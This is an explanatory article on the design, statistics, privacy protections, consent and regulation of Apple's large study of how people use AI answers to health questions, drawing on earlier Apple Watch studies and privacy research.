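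A study this large can also include rare events that a smaller one would probably miss. If AI answers seriously harmed one participant in 10,000, Apple could expect about 20 cases among 200,000 people, while a trial of 1,298 would have an 88% chance of including none. Apple might still not learn of all 20, because people in hospital may not answer surveys.

All of this assumes that the study recruits 200,000 volunteers, which is far from certain. Citeline's *Apple And J&J Collaborate On Large Atrial Fibrillation Study* describes plans for 150,000 participants in Heartline, an Apple Watch trial by Apple and Johnson & Johnson, but the trial enrolled only 34,244. According to *Direct to participant enrollment in a virtual trial*, people installed its app 321,272 times, but only 11% of installations led to a completed enrollment. Heartline accepted only people aged 65 or over with Medicare coverage,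 so Apple should find recruitment easier this time. If the new study also enrolled 34,244 people, the margin of error on an overall result would still be only 0.53 percentage points, but the expected number of pregnant participants would fall to about 60.

### What a larger sample cannot repair

Selection bias is error caused by differences between the people who join or stay in a study and those who do not. Suppose 200,000 people enroll and 20% of them answer a survey late in the year. If 70% of those 40,000 people trust the app and 50% of the other 160,000 do, Apple would report 70%, but the true figure for all participants would be 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 50%, or 54%.

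The margin of error on the reported figure would be 0.45 points. Apple could therefore publish a range of 69.6% to 70.4% and still be wrong by 16 points. If ten times as many people enrolled and behaved in the same way, the range would be narrower, but the 16-point error would remain.

Researchers often try to correct this by weighting the replies so that the sample matches a known population. Apple reportedly asks for age and education, so it could give more weight to replies from groups that rarely answer. This works only if the people who answer resemble those in their group who don't. A 30-year-old graduate who deleted the app in March may trust it much less than one who still uses it every week, but weighting by age and education would treat them as interchangeable.

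Apple will have better information than age and education to adjust for dropout, because it will have the ratings that many people gave before they stopped answering. If those people had given lower ratings from the start than the people who kept answering, Apple could use that difference to adjust the late result.

Researchers could also follow up with a small random sample of the silent group. If they picked 500 of the 160,000 at random and persuaded all of them to answer, perhaps by paying them, the replies would estimate the silent group's trust to within 4.4 points. The combined figure would be about 54%, with a margin of 3.5 points. Those 500 replies would do more to correct the result than another 40,000 from people already willing to answer. In practice some of the 500 would refuse, but replies from the rest would still show whether the silent group differed from those who had answered.

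A similar problem affects ratings, because a few people may supply most of them. *Exploring engagement patterns in a reproductive health app* followed 293 users for 90 days and found that 14% of them accounted for half of all interactions. These heavy users were also much more likely to complete the follow-up survey. If 14% of Apple's participants supplied half the ratings, and they rated 90% of their answers as accurate while everyone else rated 60% as accurate, the average would be 75% across all ratings but 64% across people. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the typical participant, so Apple should publish both.

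### Who is left out

Apple's entry rules exclude people under 21, Android users and owners of older iPhones. Most people who avoid AI will exclude themselves.

The age limit excludes part of the generation that uses chatbots most. About half of adults under 30 use AI chatbots, well above the share among all adults, according to Pew figures cited by ABC News. Apple's results may therefore understate how much young people rely on health AI. They also will not show how 16-year-olds read answers about contraception or eating disorders.

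The phone requirement probably favours people with more money. Apple introduced the iPhone 15 Pro in September 2023 at $999. Some later eligible models cost less, but a person with a cheap Android phone or a five-year-old iPhone cannot join. Apple did not say in its announcement how many US adults own an eligible phone or how they differ from other adults.

Income could affect the results because it shapes what people use health AI for. Someone with good insurance may ask the app about a lump before seeing a doctor, while someone without insurance may ask it instead of seeing one. If the study includes few uninsured people, it will overstate how much the country as a whole uses health AI to prepare for appointments. Apple could also underestimate the harm from false reassurance, since people who can't easily afford a second opinion are less likely to get one.

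The Heart & Movement Study shows how far an Apple sample can differ from the public. Truslow and colleagues report that 74% of its participants were male, 62% were college graduates, and the mean age was 39. On a ten-step ladder of social status, 48% placed themselves on one of the top four steps and 15% on one of the bottom four. If well-educated people understand the app's answers better, a sample like this would make the answers seem clearer than they are to most Americans.

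The AI study may attract a different mix of volunteers, since it doesn't require a watch and people join for different reasons. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* compares two large, similar studies of irregular heartbeats, one of Apple Watch owners and one of Fitbit owners. Women made up 42% of the Apple sample and 71% of the Fitbit sample. Apple therefore needs to publish the makeup of its sample, because nobody can reliably infer it from the brand of phone.

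Average trust in AI will probably be higher in the study because it doesn't include people who avoid AI. This matters little if Apple wants to describe people who choose to use health AI, but much more if it uses the results to decide whether to put AI answers in the Health app on every iPhone, where people who never asked for them would see them. Only about a third of US adults in KFF's poll had used chatbots for health information, so most iPhone owners may never have done so.

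### How many people stay

Most people who download a research app soon stop using it. Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2020), in *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies*, combined records from eight US app studies with 109,914 participants. Over the first 12 weeks, the median participant stayed for 5.5 days and completed tasks on two of those days. In a typical study, more than half of the participants left within a week.

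Retention varied widely. In two of the studies, participants referred by their clinicians stayed for a median of 44 days, compared with 4 days for people with the same diseases who had found the study themselves. Participants in the only study that paid them stayed for a median of 26 days, the longest of the eight, but that study was also a trial of treatments for depression, which may be why they stayed. People aged 60 and over stayed longer than younger adults. Black, Hispanic and Asian participants were more common among those who used the apps least.

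Those studies ran between 2014 and 2019, and some later ones have retained participants better. In the Heart & Movement Study, only 28% of participants had permanently stopped sending data after a year, but the response rate to its monthly stress survey fell from 70% to 32% over the same period. If Apple's AI study enrolled all 200,000 volunteers and followed that pattern, about 65,000 people would answer a survey at the end of the first year.

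In its new study, Apple may be able to follow many participants' heart rates for a year but get their opinions only in the first month. A watch keeps recording after its owner has forgotten about the research, but a participant has to open the AI app, think of a question and rate the answer. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, which followed 614 people with depression for up to two years, found a similar gap. Of those who stopped completing surveys after eight weeks, 45% continued to share Fitbit data, for an average of 42 weeks.

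People can stay enrolled in a study while completing few of its questionnaires. *Retention and characteristics associated with remote questionnaire completion* (Carroll, Faheem and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,502 Americans who made yearly clinic visits and were paid $10 for each set of online questionnaires they completed. After four years, 94% were still enrolled, but the median participant had completed 8 of a possible 16 sets. Older, white and more educated participants completed more.

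Heartline shows that a study can keep most participants answering surveys. *The Heartline Experience* (2025) reports that participants completed 82% of surveys at one year and 76% at two years. The study used reminders, health education and points awarded for taking part. All participants were at least 65, and people that age tend to stay in studies longer anyway, so Apple should not expect the same result from younger people without a similar effort. Apple's announcement mentions no payment or other reward.

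Dropout is usually not random, which makes it more damaging. *Digital health interventions for all?* lists younger age, less education, lower income and poorer health among the predictors of leaving. In the depression study, the least engaged participants had the most severe symptoms. Pratap and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with the disease under study stayed longer than people without it. People who are ill may be more likely to stay in a study about their illness but more likely to leave one that feels like extra work. Apple's study could be either kind, depending on what the researchers ask.

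Truslow and colleagues, including Apple's Sumbul Desai, found that dropout made the Heart & Movement sample even less representative than at the start. They responded with local campaigns, social media advertising and recruitment through friends and relatives. Apple therefore knows about the problem, but it has not said how it will address it in the AI study.

Some people will leave the AI study for harmless reasons. A healthy person may ask two questions, get good answers and have nothing else to ask. Someone else may delete the app after one frightening answer. Their records would look almost the same, so Apple would learn a lot by asking people who stop using the app why they stopped.

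### The Apple Heart Study

Apple has recruited on this scale before. In the Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, researchers tested whether the Apple Watch could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Participants enrolled online and used their own phones and watches. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* credits this design for much of the study's success in recruiting more than 419,000 people in eight months.

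If the watch detected an irregular pulse, the participant received a notification, spoke to a doctor by video and got a heart monitor in the post. The monitor was a patch that recorded the heart's electrical activity for up to a week. The numbers below come from the expert statement and *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 |
| Received a notification | 2,161 (0.52%) |
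| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 |
| Had atrial fibrillation on the patch | 153 |

Only about a fifth of the people notified supplied usable patch data. Of those, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing the patch. If everyone notified had supplied usable data, the share could have been anywhere from 7% to 86%, depending on the 1,711 people whose results are missing.

The study's most quoted result is more favourable. When the watch notified someone who was wearing the patch, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same moment 84% of the time. This is compatible with the 34%, because atrial fibrillation often comes and goes and may have stopped before the patch arrived. Although the study had 419,297 participants, the 95% confidence interval for this main estimate of accuracy runs from 76% to 92%, about as wide as one would expect from a sample of 80 people.

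*What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* points out that participants in this and similar studies recruited themselves and already owned the devices. Their mean age in the Apple Heart Study was 41, although atrial fibrillation is mainly a disease of older people. Among participants aged 65 and over, 3.2% received a notification, compared with 0.52% overall, so the overall rate depended heavily on who had joined. The article also notes that the watches' sensitivity, the share of real cases they detect, remains unknown. The study could not measure it because researchers sent patches only to people who had received a notification, and nobody checked the rest for missed cases.

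Defenders of the study can reply that it was meant to test how a notification performs in ordinary use, which did not require a sample that represented the whole country. It showed that notifications were rare and that most of those the researchers could check were right. *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables* acknowledges that few people returned patches, but credits the study with identifying over-65s as the group most likely to benefit from screening. This is a fair defence of what the researchers measured, but it does not address the missed cases, and the 84% might not hold in a group where atrial fibrillation is more or less common.

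The AI study could lose people in the same way. Suppose its guardrail responded to a worrying question from 0.5% of 200,000 participants, or 1,000 people, and a fifth of them later told Apple what happened. Apple could use those 200 replies to estimate the share of warnings that were justified, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. It would still know nothing about the urgent questions that the guardrail missed.

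### Why effects need a comparison group

To measure an app's effect on people, researchers need to know what would have happened to them without it. A comparison group provides an estimate, as in a much smaller Apple Watch trial. The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026) describes how Dutch researchers randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over, all at raised risk of stroke, to six months of Apple Watch monitoring or standard care. According to epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026), the researchers found atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the standard-care group.

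Without the second group, the researchers might have credited the watch with the whole 9.6%. The comparison suggests that ordinary care would have found about a quarter of those cases anyway. The Apple Heart Study had no comparison group, so even with 419,297 participants it could not show how many cases ordinary care would have found.

The differences between people who share HealthKit data and people who don't could by themselves make the data look useful. Suppose graduates understand 80% of answers, other people understand 60%, and sharing data makes no difference to understanding. If 75% of the sharers are graduates, sharers will understand 75% of answers on average. If 40% of the non-sharers are graduates, non-sharers will understand 68%. Apple would find that sharers did 7 percentage points better, but only because more of them were graduates.

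Apple could adjust for education more easily than for how worried people are, how closely they follow their own health or how much they already trusted Apple. The problem may be greatest for lab results, because only about 10% of participants in the Heart & Movement Study shared clinical records. Many others could not, because their hospitals' systems did not support it or the process was too demanding. People who manage to share their records may be unusually organised, or ill enough to think it worth the trouble.

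Randomly choosing which answers use sharers' data would remove these differences, except those due to chance. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* describes a trial that used the same principle with 108 heart patients. Over about six months, software decided at random 70,552 times whether to send a participant a text message. Researchers could then compare the same people's activity with and without a message, which is why so few participants were enough.

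A health chatbot is harder to test this way, because an explanation on Monday may help someone understand a different answer on Thursday. Apple could avoid this by assigning each person to one version for the whole study. It would then need more people, so the large sample would help. Apple would need about 8,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in comprehension from 70% to 72%. It could test several features at once, such as citations, plain-language wording and personal data. It should exempt urgent questions from the test, where leaving out a participant's heart rate could be dangerous.

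Dropout can bias even a randomized comparison. If people who dislike one version of the app leave, the remaining users will make that version look better than it is. Apple would therefore have to compare everyone it assigned, including people who had stopped using the app. Pratap and colleagues suggest waiting a week or two before assigning anyone, so that people who lose interest immediately never enter the comparison. This makes the result more precise but limits it to people who are already fairly committed.

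Apple has not disclosed any random assignment or comparison group. Neither appears in its announcement or in the reports by ABC News and Technopolis News, and there is no known public registration that would show whether the study uses either. The consent form in the app may give more detail.

Comparing versions of the app would still not show whether using it is better than not using it. To find out, Apple could ask a random tenth of new participants to wait three months for access and survey them in the meantime. Many of them would presumably use ChatGPT or a search engine while they waited, as the Oxford control group could, which would make the comparison more realistic. Heartline similarly had a group without a watch, with one person for every three in the watch group. Apple can form such a group only from people who have not yet started using the app, so it would have to decide while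 enrollment is still open.

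## Where participants' questions and health data go

A participant might ask the study app about a lump, a missed period or how much they drink. Apple makes only general commitments about such data in its announcement. It says that nobody will use study data to train AI models, that participants decide whether to share HealthKit data and survey replies, and that Apple has security measures for "the study data it maintains".

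Inquisitr and Technopolis News attribute to Apple two more specific promises that do not appear there: the phone removes identifying details from each question, and OpenEvidence deletes questions and answers within 24 hours. Neither outlet quotes a document, and both reports may come from the same briefing. The consent form in the app should contain the actual terms. Until someone outside the study publishes it, the two promises are plausible but unconfirmed.

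### From the phone to Apple and OpenEvidence

| Data | What Apple or reporters have stated | What Apple has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The phone removes identifying details; OpenEvidence receives the rest and deletes it within 24 hours | Whether Apple keeps a copy, and for how long |
| Answers | OpenEvidence deletes them within 24 hours | Who stores the plain-language version the participant saw |
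| HealthKit data | Participants choose whether to share it | Whether OpenEvidence receives any readings, and how many months of data Apple collects |
| Ratings and comments | Participants give them in the app | Whether OpenEvidence sees them, and whether the phone removes names from comments |
| Survey replies | Participants choose whether to answer | Who can read them, and how long Apple keeps them |
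| Age and education | The app reportedly asks for them at enrollment | Whether the app also asks for a birth date or postcode |
| Contact details | Nothing | Whether the app collects them, and whether Apple's staff can read them |

Technopolis News adds that data reaches a "secure third-party cloud provider" after the phone anonymizes it. This could be the company whose computers OpenEvidence rents, in which case it might hold each question for a day. It could also be a separate company that stores the study's records for Apple, and it might then hold years of ratings, surveys and heart-rate readings.

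Encryption can protect a question on its way to OpenEvidence and in storage, but the company's software ordinarily has to decrypt it for a language model to write an answer. Some OpenEvidence engineers may be able to read the question, depending on the company's internal controls. If OpenEvidence licenses its model from a larger developer, that developer may also receive the text.

OpenEvidence could also learn a participant's rough location from the network address that an internet connection normally reveals. Apple could hide the address by passing questions through its own servers. It could also give each conversation a new random code, so that OpenEvidence could not link a participant's question about insomnia in March to the same person's question about antidepressants in January. Apple has not described either measure.

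Apple has not said whether its software sends a participant's HealthKit readings to OpenEvidence with the question or adds them to the answer afterwards. If it adds them afterwards, OpenEvidence does not need to receive them.

Apple probably holds the fullest record. Its researchers need some kind of code to connect each participant's ratings with their survey replies, so that they can find out whether people who trusted an answer also understood it. Inquisitr, crediting the technology site Unite.AI, reports that under the study app's App Store privacy label, Apple may collect identifiers and link them to a user's identity, for analytics and to make the app work. An identifier on these labels is something like an account or device number.

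The label and the promise about removing details can both be accurate. The phone may send OpenEvidence a question without a name while Apple's records connect the question to a participant. In that case, "anonymized" would describe only what OpenEvidence receives.

### Apple's terms for its Research app

Apple publishes much more about its existing Research app, which hosts the Apple Health Study and other studies. That app's terms date from December 2025 and may not apply to the new app, but they show what Apple has promised before.

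Anyone joining a study in the Research app must give a name, email address, phone number and date of birth. Sex and ethnicity are optional. Apple says it cannot read the contact details or the full date of birth, and that the phone checks whether the person is eligible. The app encrypts data on the phone if the owner has set a passcode, and again when it sends data to servers that Apple manages. Apple also collects data on how people use the app, such as which notifications they respond to and how many tasks they finish.

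Each of these Apple studies has its own data storage period, which is given in its consent form along with the steps for withdrawing. Participants can stop sharing data with a study at any time, but deleting the Research app only pauses data collection.

The Research app's App Store label lists identifiers, usage data and diagnostics as "not linked" to the user, while Unite.AI reportedly found them listed as linked for the study app. The newer study app may need accounts or some other feature that the Research app handles differently. Neither label is a full list of what the app collects. Apple's rules let developers leave out data collected with informed consent in health research that an ethics board has approved, and the Research app's label lists no health data even though the app collects it.

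Apple could not simply copy the Research app's terms into the new study. The Research app asks for a name in a labeled field, so software can identify exactly what to encrypt, but participants in the study app can type their name, their employer's name or their sister's diagnosis anywhere in a question. The Research app also sends data to servers that Apple manages, while the new study depends on sending questions to another company.

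### What deletion within 24 hours achieves

Fast deletion limits how much a thief could steal. Suppose participants ask 20,000 questions a day. Someone who broke into OpenEvidence's systems and copied everything one night would get about 20,000 questions. If OpenEvidence kept every question, the same theft a year into the study would expose 7.3 million. An intruder who stayed in the system unnoticed could still copy each day's questions before OpenEvidence deleted them.

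The reports do not make clear whether the 24 hours apply to backups, error logs or copies held by OpenEvidence's suppliers. OpenEvidence might also keep information derived from the questions, such as how many concerned migraine, without keeping the questions. Such information would reveal little about any one person but could be useful to a company considering a consumer product.

A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a US judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had to keep preserving new conversations until September, even though the users had no part in the dispute. OpenEvidence could face a similar order if, for example, someone sued over an answer.

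None of this limits what Apple keeps. A company can handle data without storing it. According to Apple's *Consumer Health Personal Data Privacy Policy*, Apple briefly decrypts a buyer's payment details, encrypts them again for the merchant and keeps nothing that personally identifies the buyer. Apple could pass health questions to OpenEvidence in the same way, but it would still have to keep at least a sample of the questions and answers for reviewers to check.

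Researchers normally keep participants' data, since other scientists may need to check a published result years later. Apple could reduce the privacy risk by storing the text of the questions separately from the identifiers, letting only a few reviewers read it and setting a date for destroying it. Apple has not said in its announcement whether it will do any of these.

### What the ban on training leaves open

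A language model trained on participants' questions might later reproduce parts of them for strangers, and its developer could not easily remove one person's question from the model. Apple's promise addresses that risk.

Apple can still learn a great deal from the data without training a model on it. Suppose 3,000 participants read "your test was negative" as bad news. Apple could instruct the model to write "the test did not find the disease" instead, change the layout of the answers or drop the feature from a future product. It could also use the ratings to choose between two suppliers' models. All of these steps fit the study's stated aim of informing the design of health AI.

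Some uses are harder to classify. An Apple employee might read 500 questions about chest pain, write 500 similar ones and train a model on those. The employee would not have used study data directly, but the new questions would draw heavily on it. If the guardrail relies on an AI model, the most obvious way to improve it would be to train it on the urgent questions it missed, but a strict reading of the promise forbids this.

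Apple states the promise without saying who must keep it. A reader would naturally assume that it binds OpenEvidence as well as Apple, and Technopolis News reports it as applying to the data in general. A contract between the two companies could clarify whether OpenEvidence is bound, but they have not published one.

### How a question can identify a person without a name

A hypothetical participant writes that she is 43, teaches chemistry at a particular high school and is expecting twins. She asks whether she can keep taking lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug. The phone removes the school's name. A week later she asks whether the 40-minute drive to the nearest hospital is too far, and mentions that her husband runs the town's fire department.

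Neither question contains her name, but anyone from the town who saw both would recognize her and learn that she has epilepsy. A stranger could probably find her with a few searches for fire chiefs and chemistry teachers.

Apple's software could remove her job and her husband's, but identifying details are often needed to answer a health question. Removing her age, the pregnancy or the drug would make the answer worse because all three affect the medical advice, and even her job might matter if she handles chemicals.

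Apple acknowledges that removing identifiers can fail. In a separate programme, iPhone owners can let Apple analyse their health records, and software first removes data such as names and phone numbers. Apple's *Improve Health Records & Privacy* says "it is possible that Apple may receive identifiable data" and that Apple will delete any it finds. Typed questions are less predictable than hospital records, so identifiers are probably harder to remove from them.

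In the best-known failure, AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users in 2006, replacing each name with a number. Barbaro and Zeller, reporters at *The New York Times*, traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Her searches included local businesses, people who shared her surname and "numb fingers". Software that removed names and places would have made her harder to find, so the case is stronger evidence against releasing raw text than against Apple's method.

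Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing such a method in *Beyond Memorization*. They had language models infer personal details such as location, age, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. After a commercial tool anonymized the comments, the models could still infer many of the details from context and style. Inferring someone's city and income leaves far fewer people to choose from, though it doesn't reveal their name. Models have become much more capable since 2023.

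Health measurements can identify people too. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (2018), Na, Yang and colleagues used basic demographic details and 20-minute averages of activity readings from 4,720 US adults. Their software matched 94.9% of the adults to other records of their own activity. A real attacker would first need a second set of activity data with names attached, which an employer's fitness programme might hold, so an attack on step counts is less likely than the 94.9% suggests.

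A few demographic details can be enough to identify someone. Sweeney (2000) estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of postcode, birth date and sex. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation with newer census data and got 63%. Age in years and level of education, which the study app reportedly asks for, identify almost nobody on their own. If the app also collects full birth dates and postcodes, the risk of identification is much higher.

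Most participants will ask things like how to sleep better, and nobody could trace a single question like that to the person who asked it. The risk of being identified grows with the number of questions stored under the same code and with how unusual the person's circumstances are. People with rare diseases or in small towns therefore have the most reason to ask how Apple stores their questions.

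### Which US privacy laws apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health plans, most doctors and hospitals, companies that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. A hospital must therefore protect a lab result in its own records. But if a patient downloads the result to an iPhone and shares it with an app whose developer does not work for the hospital, HIPAA generally does not protect the app's copy.

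Running a study does not make Apple a health care provider, and Apple has named no hospital as a partner in this one. OpenEvidence may have duties under HIPAA when a hospital's doctors enter patients' details, but a participant typing into Apple's app is not doing so as a hospital's patient. Apple says it stores Research app data in a system designed to meet HIPAA's technical safeguards. Those safeguards are a useful security standard, but meeting them voluntarily does not give participants legal rights under HIPAA.

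Apple also does not have to follow HIPAA's definition of de-identified data. A hospital can meet that definition by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates more exact than a year and any other unique characteristic, as long as it does not know that the remaining data could identify someone. It can also have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. Apple has not said whether its software meets either test. To meet the first, the software would have to remove the date from a question about "my appointment on 3 March".

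The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap left by HIPAA. Its Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies that offer personal health records, which can include apps that can draw health information from several sources. After a breach, the company must tell the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company must tell the FTC at the same time. If 500 or more of them live in one state, it must also notify the media there. A contractor that discovers a breach must tell the company it works for.

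Under this rule, a breach includes sharing data without permission as well as a break-in. In the FTC's first case under the rule, in 2023, the discount-drug company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to report that it had disclosed users' health information to Facebook, Google and others.

The study app can combine typed questions with readings from HealthKit, so it has the technical features the rule requires. But the rule also requires that the record be managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual, and Apple could argue that it keeps study records for research. Even if the rule applies, it mainly requires companies to report breaches. It does not limit storage or stop Apple from using data in ways participants have authorised.

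The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers. If Apple promised deletion within 24 hours while knowing that OpenEvidence kept questions for a month, the FTC could pursue Apple even if no one had stolen the questions. Precise promises are easier to enforce than a general commitment to security, which is another reason the exact wording of the consent form matters.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company can reasonably link to a person, including what it infers from other data. The company needs consent to collect more than it needs to provide the service a person asked for, and separate consent to share more than that service requires. People can ask to see their data and have it deleted, and the company must pass a deletion request on to others that received the data. Residents can sue over violations.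 Nevada has a similar law but leaves enforcement to the state.

Washington's law exempts information used in public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest, which could cover much of Apple's study. An institutional review board or similar independent body must approve and monitor the research, and must find that the company has taken reasonable steps against privacy risks, including re-identification. If Apple's study meets these conditions, participants in Washington would rely mainly on the consent form for their rights over research data. Later use of the same data to design a commercial product might fall outside the exemption, depending on how closely that use was tied to the research.

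These laws would not necessarily keep study records out of court. A prosecutor in a state that bans abortion might demand a participant's questions about abortion pills, or a spouse's lawyer in a custody dispute might want questions about alcohol. OpenEvidence could not hand over questions it had already deleted, but Apple might still have them.

Researchers can protect such records with a Certificate of Confidentiality. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives one automatically to studies it funds that collect identifiable, sensitive information. Researchers without federal funding can apply, though the NIH may refuse. The certificate bars researchers from disclosing that information, or copies of it, in civil, criminal or other legal proceedings unless the participant consents. The certificate also covers data without names if there is even a very small risk that someone could identify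 a participant, so it could cover the chemistry teacher's questions.

A certificate does not override laws that require researchers to report, for example, some infectious diseases, and it does not protect data from hackers. Apple does not mention one in its announcement. If the study has a certificate, the consent form should describe it and its exceptions.

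## Consent, ethical review and who answers for the research

Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in research after learning what it involves, what its risks are and that they have the right to leave. Apple presents the consent form inside the study app, and there is no known public copy.

Apple does not name a principal investigator, the researcher responsible for a study's conduct, in its announcement. It also does not name an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. The study has no known entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register. Apple appears to be the sponsor, since it launched the study and designed the app, but it does not call itself the sponsor.

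The study may still have had ethical review. Companies often leave such details out of press releases, and consent forms normally include them. Still, Apple (2025) named Calum MacRae of Brigham and Women's Hospital as principal investigator when it announced the Apple Health Study.

### What participants need to know

People often mistake research for care, an error that ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. An app that answers personal health questions makes this mistake easy. Apple should therefore explain in the consent form that it wants to learn how people use AI answers and that it may use the findings in its own products. If it randomly gives people different versions of the answers, it should tell them so, even if it doesn't tell them which version they have.

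The most serious risk is that someone acts on an answer that is wrong or that they have misread. Apple publicly warns participants to ask a clinician to "verify medical information", but does not describe what could happen to them. John Brownstein's comment to ABC News about false reassurance and delayed care comes closer. A consent form could say more bluntly that the app may tell you a symptom can wait when you need emergency care.

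Participants also need to know that the study has no live medical monitoring. Someone who types at two in the morning that they have chest pain might assume a nurse will see it.

Apple may discover that an answer was dangerous only after a participant has received it. Suppose physicians reviewing old answers in March find that the app told someone in January to ignore a warning sign of a stroke. Apple could alert that person only if it could still connect the answer to them, and stronger privacy protections make that harder. The person's doctor may not know about the app, since ICT&health notes that patients get such explanations from systems outside the healthcare organisation. Apple should tell participants in advance whether it would contact them in such a case.

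The AI study's minimum age of 21 may be related to consent. The 2025 study's minimum age was 18 in most places, 19 in Alabama and Nebraska, and 21 in Puerto Rico, according to FindATrial's *A large-scale digital health study using Apple devices*. A single limit of 21 avoids those differences, though Apple has not given its reason. The 2025 study also excluded people who shared their iPhone or iCloud account. Apple mentions no such rule for the AI study. Without one, one person could give consent on a shared phone and another could ask the questions.

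### Leaving the study

Apple's announcement doesn't explain how to leave the study. With the existing Research app, deleting the app doesn't end participation. Participants have to open the study and tap a button to withdraw. If the new app works the same way, Apple needs to explain this before people join, because many would reasonably assume that deleting the app is enough.

US guidance generally lets researchers keep and analyse data collected before someone withdrew from a study. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects researchers to keep these data in the trials it regulates, because deleting them could hide evidence of harm.

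The same problem could arise here. Suppose 900 participants have good experiences and 80% of them trust the app, while 100 get alarming answers and only 10% of them trust it. Overall trust is 73%. If half of the 100 leave the study and Apple erases their ratings, the figure rises to about 76%, although the app is no better. Apple could reduce the conflict by erasing the text of participants' questions on request but keeping their ratings, as long as it tells them this at the start.

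### Whether people understand consent on a phone

Many research participants do not fully understand what they have agreed to, even when they can discuss it with staff. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) combined 103 studies. About three-quarters of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 55% could name at least one risk.

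On a screen, people can agree without reading anything. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Volunteers for medical research may read more carefully, but they have learned the same habits from using their phones.

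Researchers can make consent information harder to skip. The mPower study of Parkinson's disease, which began in 2015, used ResearchKit, Apple's software for building research apps. Participants had to pass a five-question quiz on the study's aims, their rights and the sharing of their data before they could sign. A quiz shows everyone the main points, but it doesn't prove lasting understanding, since people can guess until they pass.

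A useful quiz question for the AI study would be what happens if a participant describes chest pain. The right answer is that the app may suggest getting help, but nobody will call. Apple has not disclosed whether the study app includes a quiz.

### When US rules require ethical review

The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, applies to studies that federal agencies conduct or support. It requires approval by an institutional review board (IRB) with at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It also forbids consent forms that make participants give up their legal rights, such as the right to sue for negligence. Apple has mentioned no federal funding, and without it the Common Rule would probably not apply unless a partner institution had agreed to follow it.

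In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would change what they wrote. It relied on its terms of use instead of asking for their consent. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, the journal's editor added a note of concern, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Most of the anger was over the lack of consent. Apple does ask for consent, but the gap in federal law remains.

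Some states narrow the gap in federal coverage. Maryland, for example, requires anyone conducting research on people there to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for the work. Apple is recruiting nationwide, so that requirement could cover its participants in Maryland, although lawyers might dispute whether a company in California conducts research in Maryland through an app.

FDA rules can also make review mandatory. If the study tests a medical device, Apple needs informed consent and IRB approval regardless of who funds it. If the device could pose a serious risk to participants, Apple also needs the FDA's permission before starting.

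Apple's App Store rules require more of private research than federal law does. Any app that conducts health research on people must get their consent and explain the study's purpose and length, its risks and benefits, how it handles and shares data, whom to contact and how to withdraw. The developer must also have approval from "an independent ethics review board" and show proof if Apple asks.

This rule is the best public reason to think that an independent board approved the AI study. But Apple wrote the rule, enforces it and is also the developer here, so outsiders cannot tell how it applied the rule to itself. Apple could show that the study was approved by publishing the board's name and the approval number.

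IRB approval has limits. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent a fake study of a surgical gel to three commercial IRBs. Two rejected it, but one approved it. Under the Common Rule, even a careful board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board following the rule would ask whether the study app could hurt participants, but not whether a later Apple product could hurt the public.

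### Health information or medical device?

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, with some exemptions. The FDA updated two guidance documents on those exemptions in January 2026. *General Wellness* covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* covers tools that advise health professionals.

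The exemption for professionals' tools depends partly on whether the user can check the reasoning behind a recommendation. OpenEvidence's product for doctors may qualify because it links to its sources, but the exemption does not cover software that advises patients. The same paragraph about a heart drug could therefore be exempt when a cardiologist reads it in OpenEvidence but not when a participant reads it in the study app. Lacking the exemption would not by itself make the study app a device, because the FDA does not regulate general health education as one.

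The FDA judges a product by its intended use, not one answer at a time, but examples show roughly where the line falls:

| What the software provides | Probable FDA position |
|---|---|
| An explanation of how exercise lowers resting heart rate | Not a device |
| A walking plan based on someone's recorded activity | General wellness, so not regulated as a device |
| Possible conditions from a checklist of common symptoms, with advice on when to see a doctor | May be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements |
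| A diagnosis of anaemia from lab results, with a dose of iron | A device |

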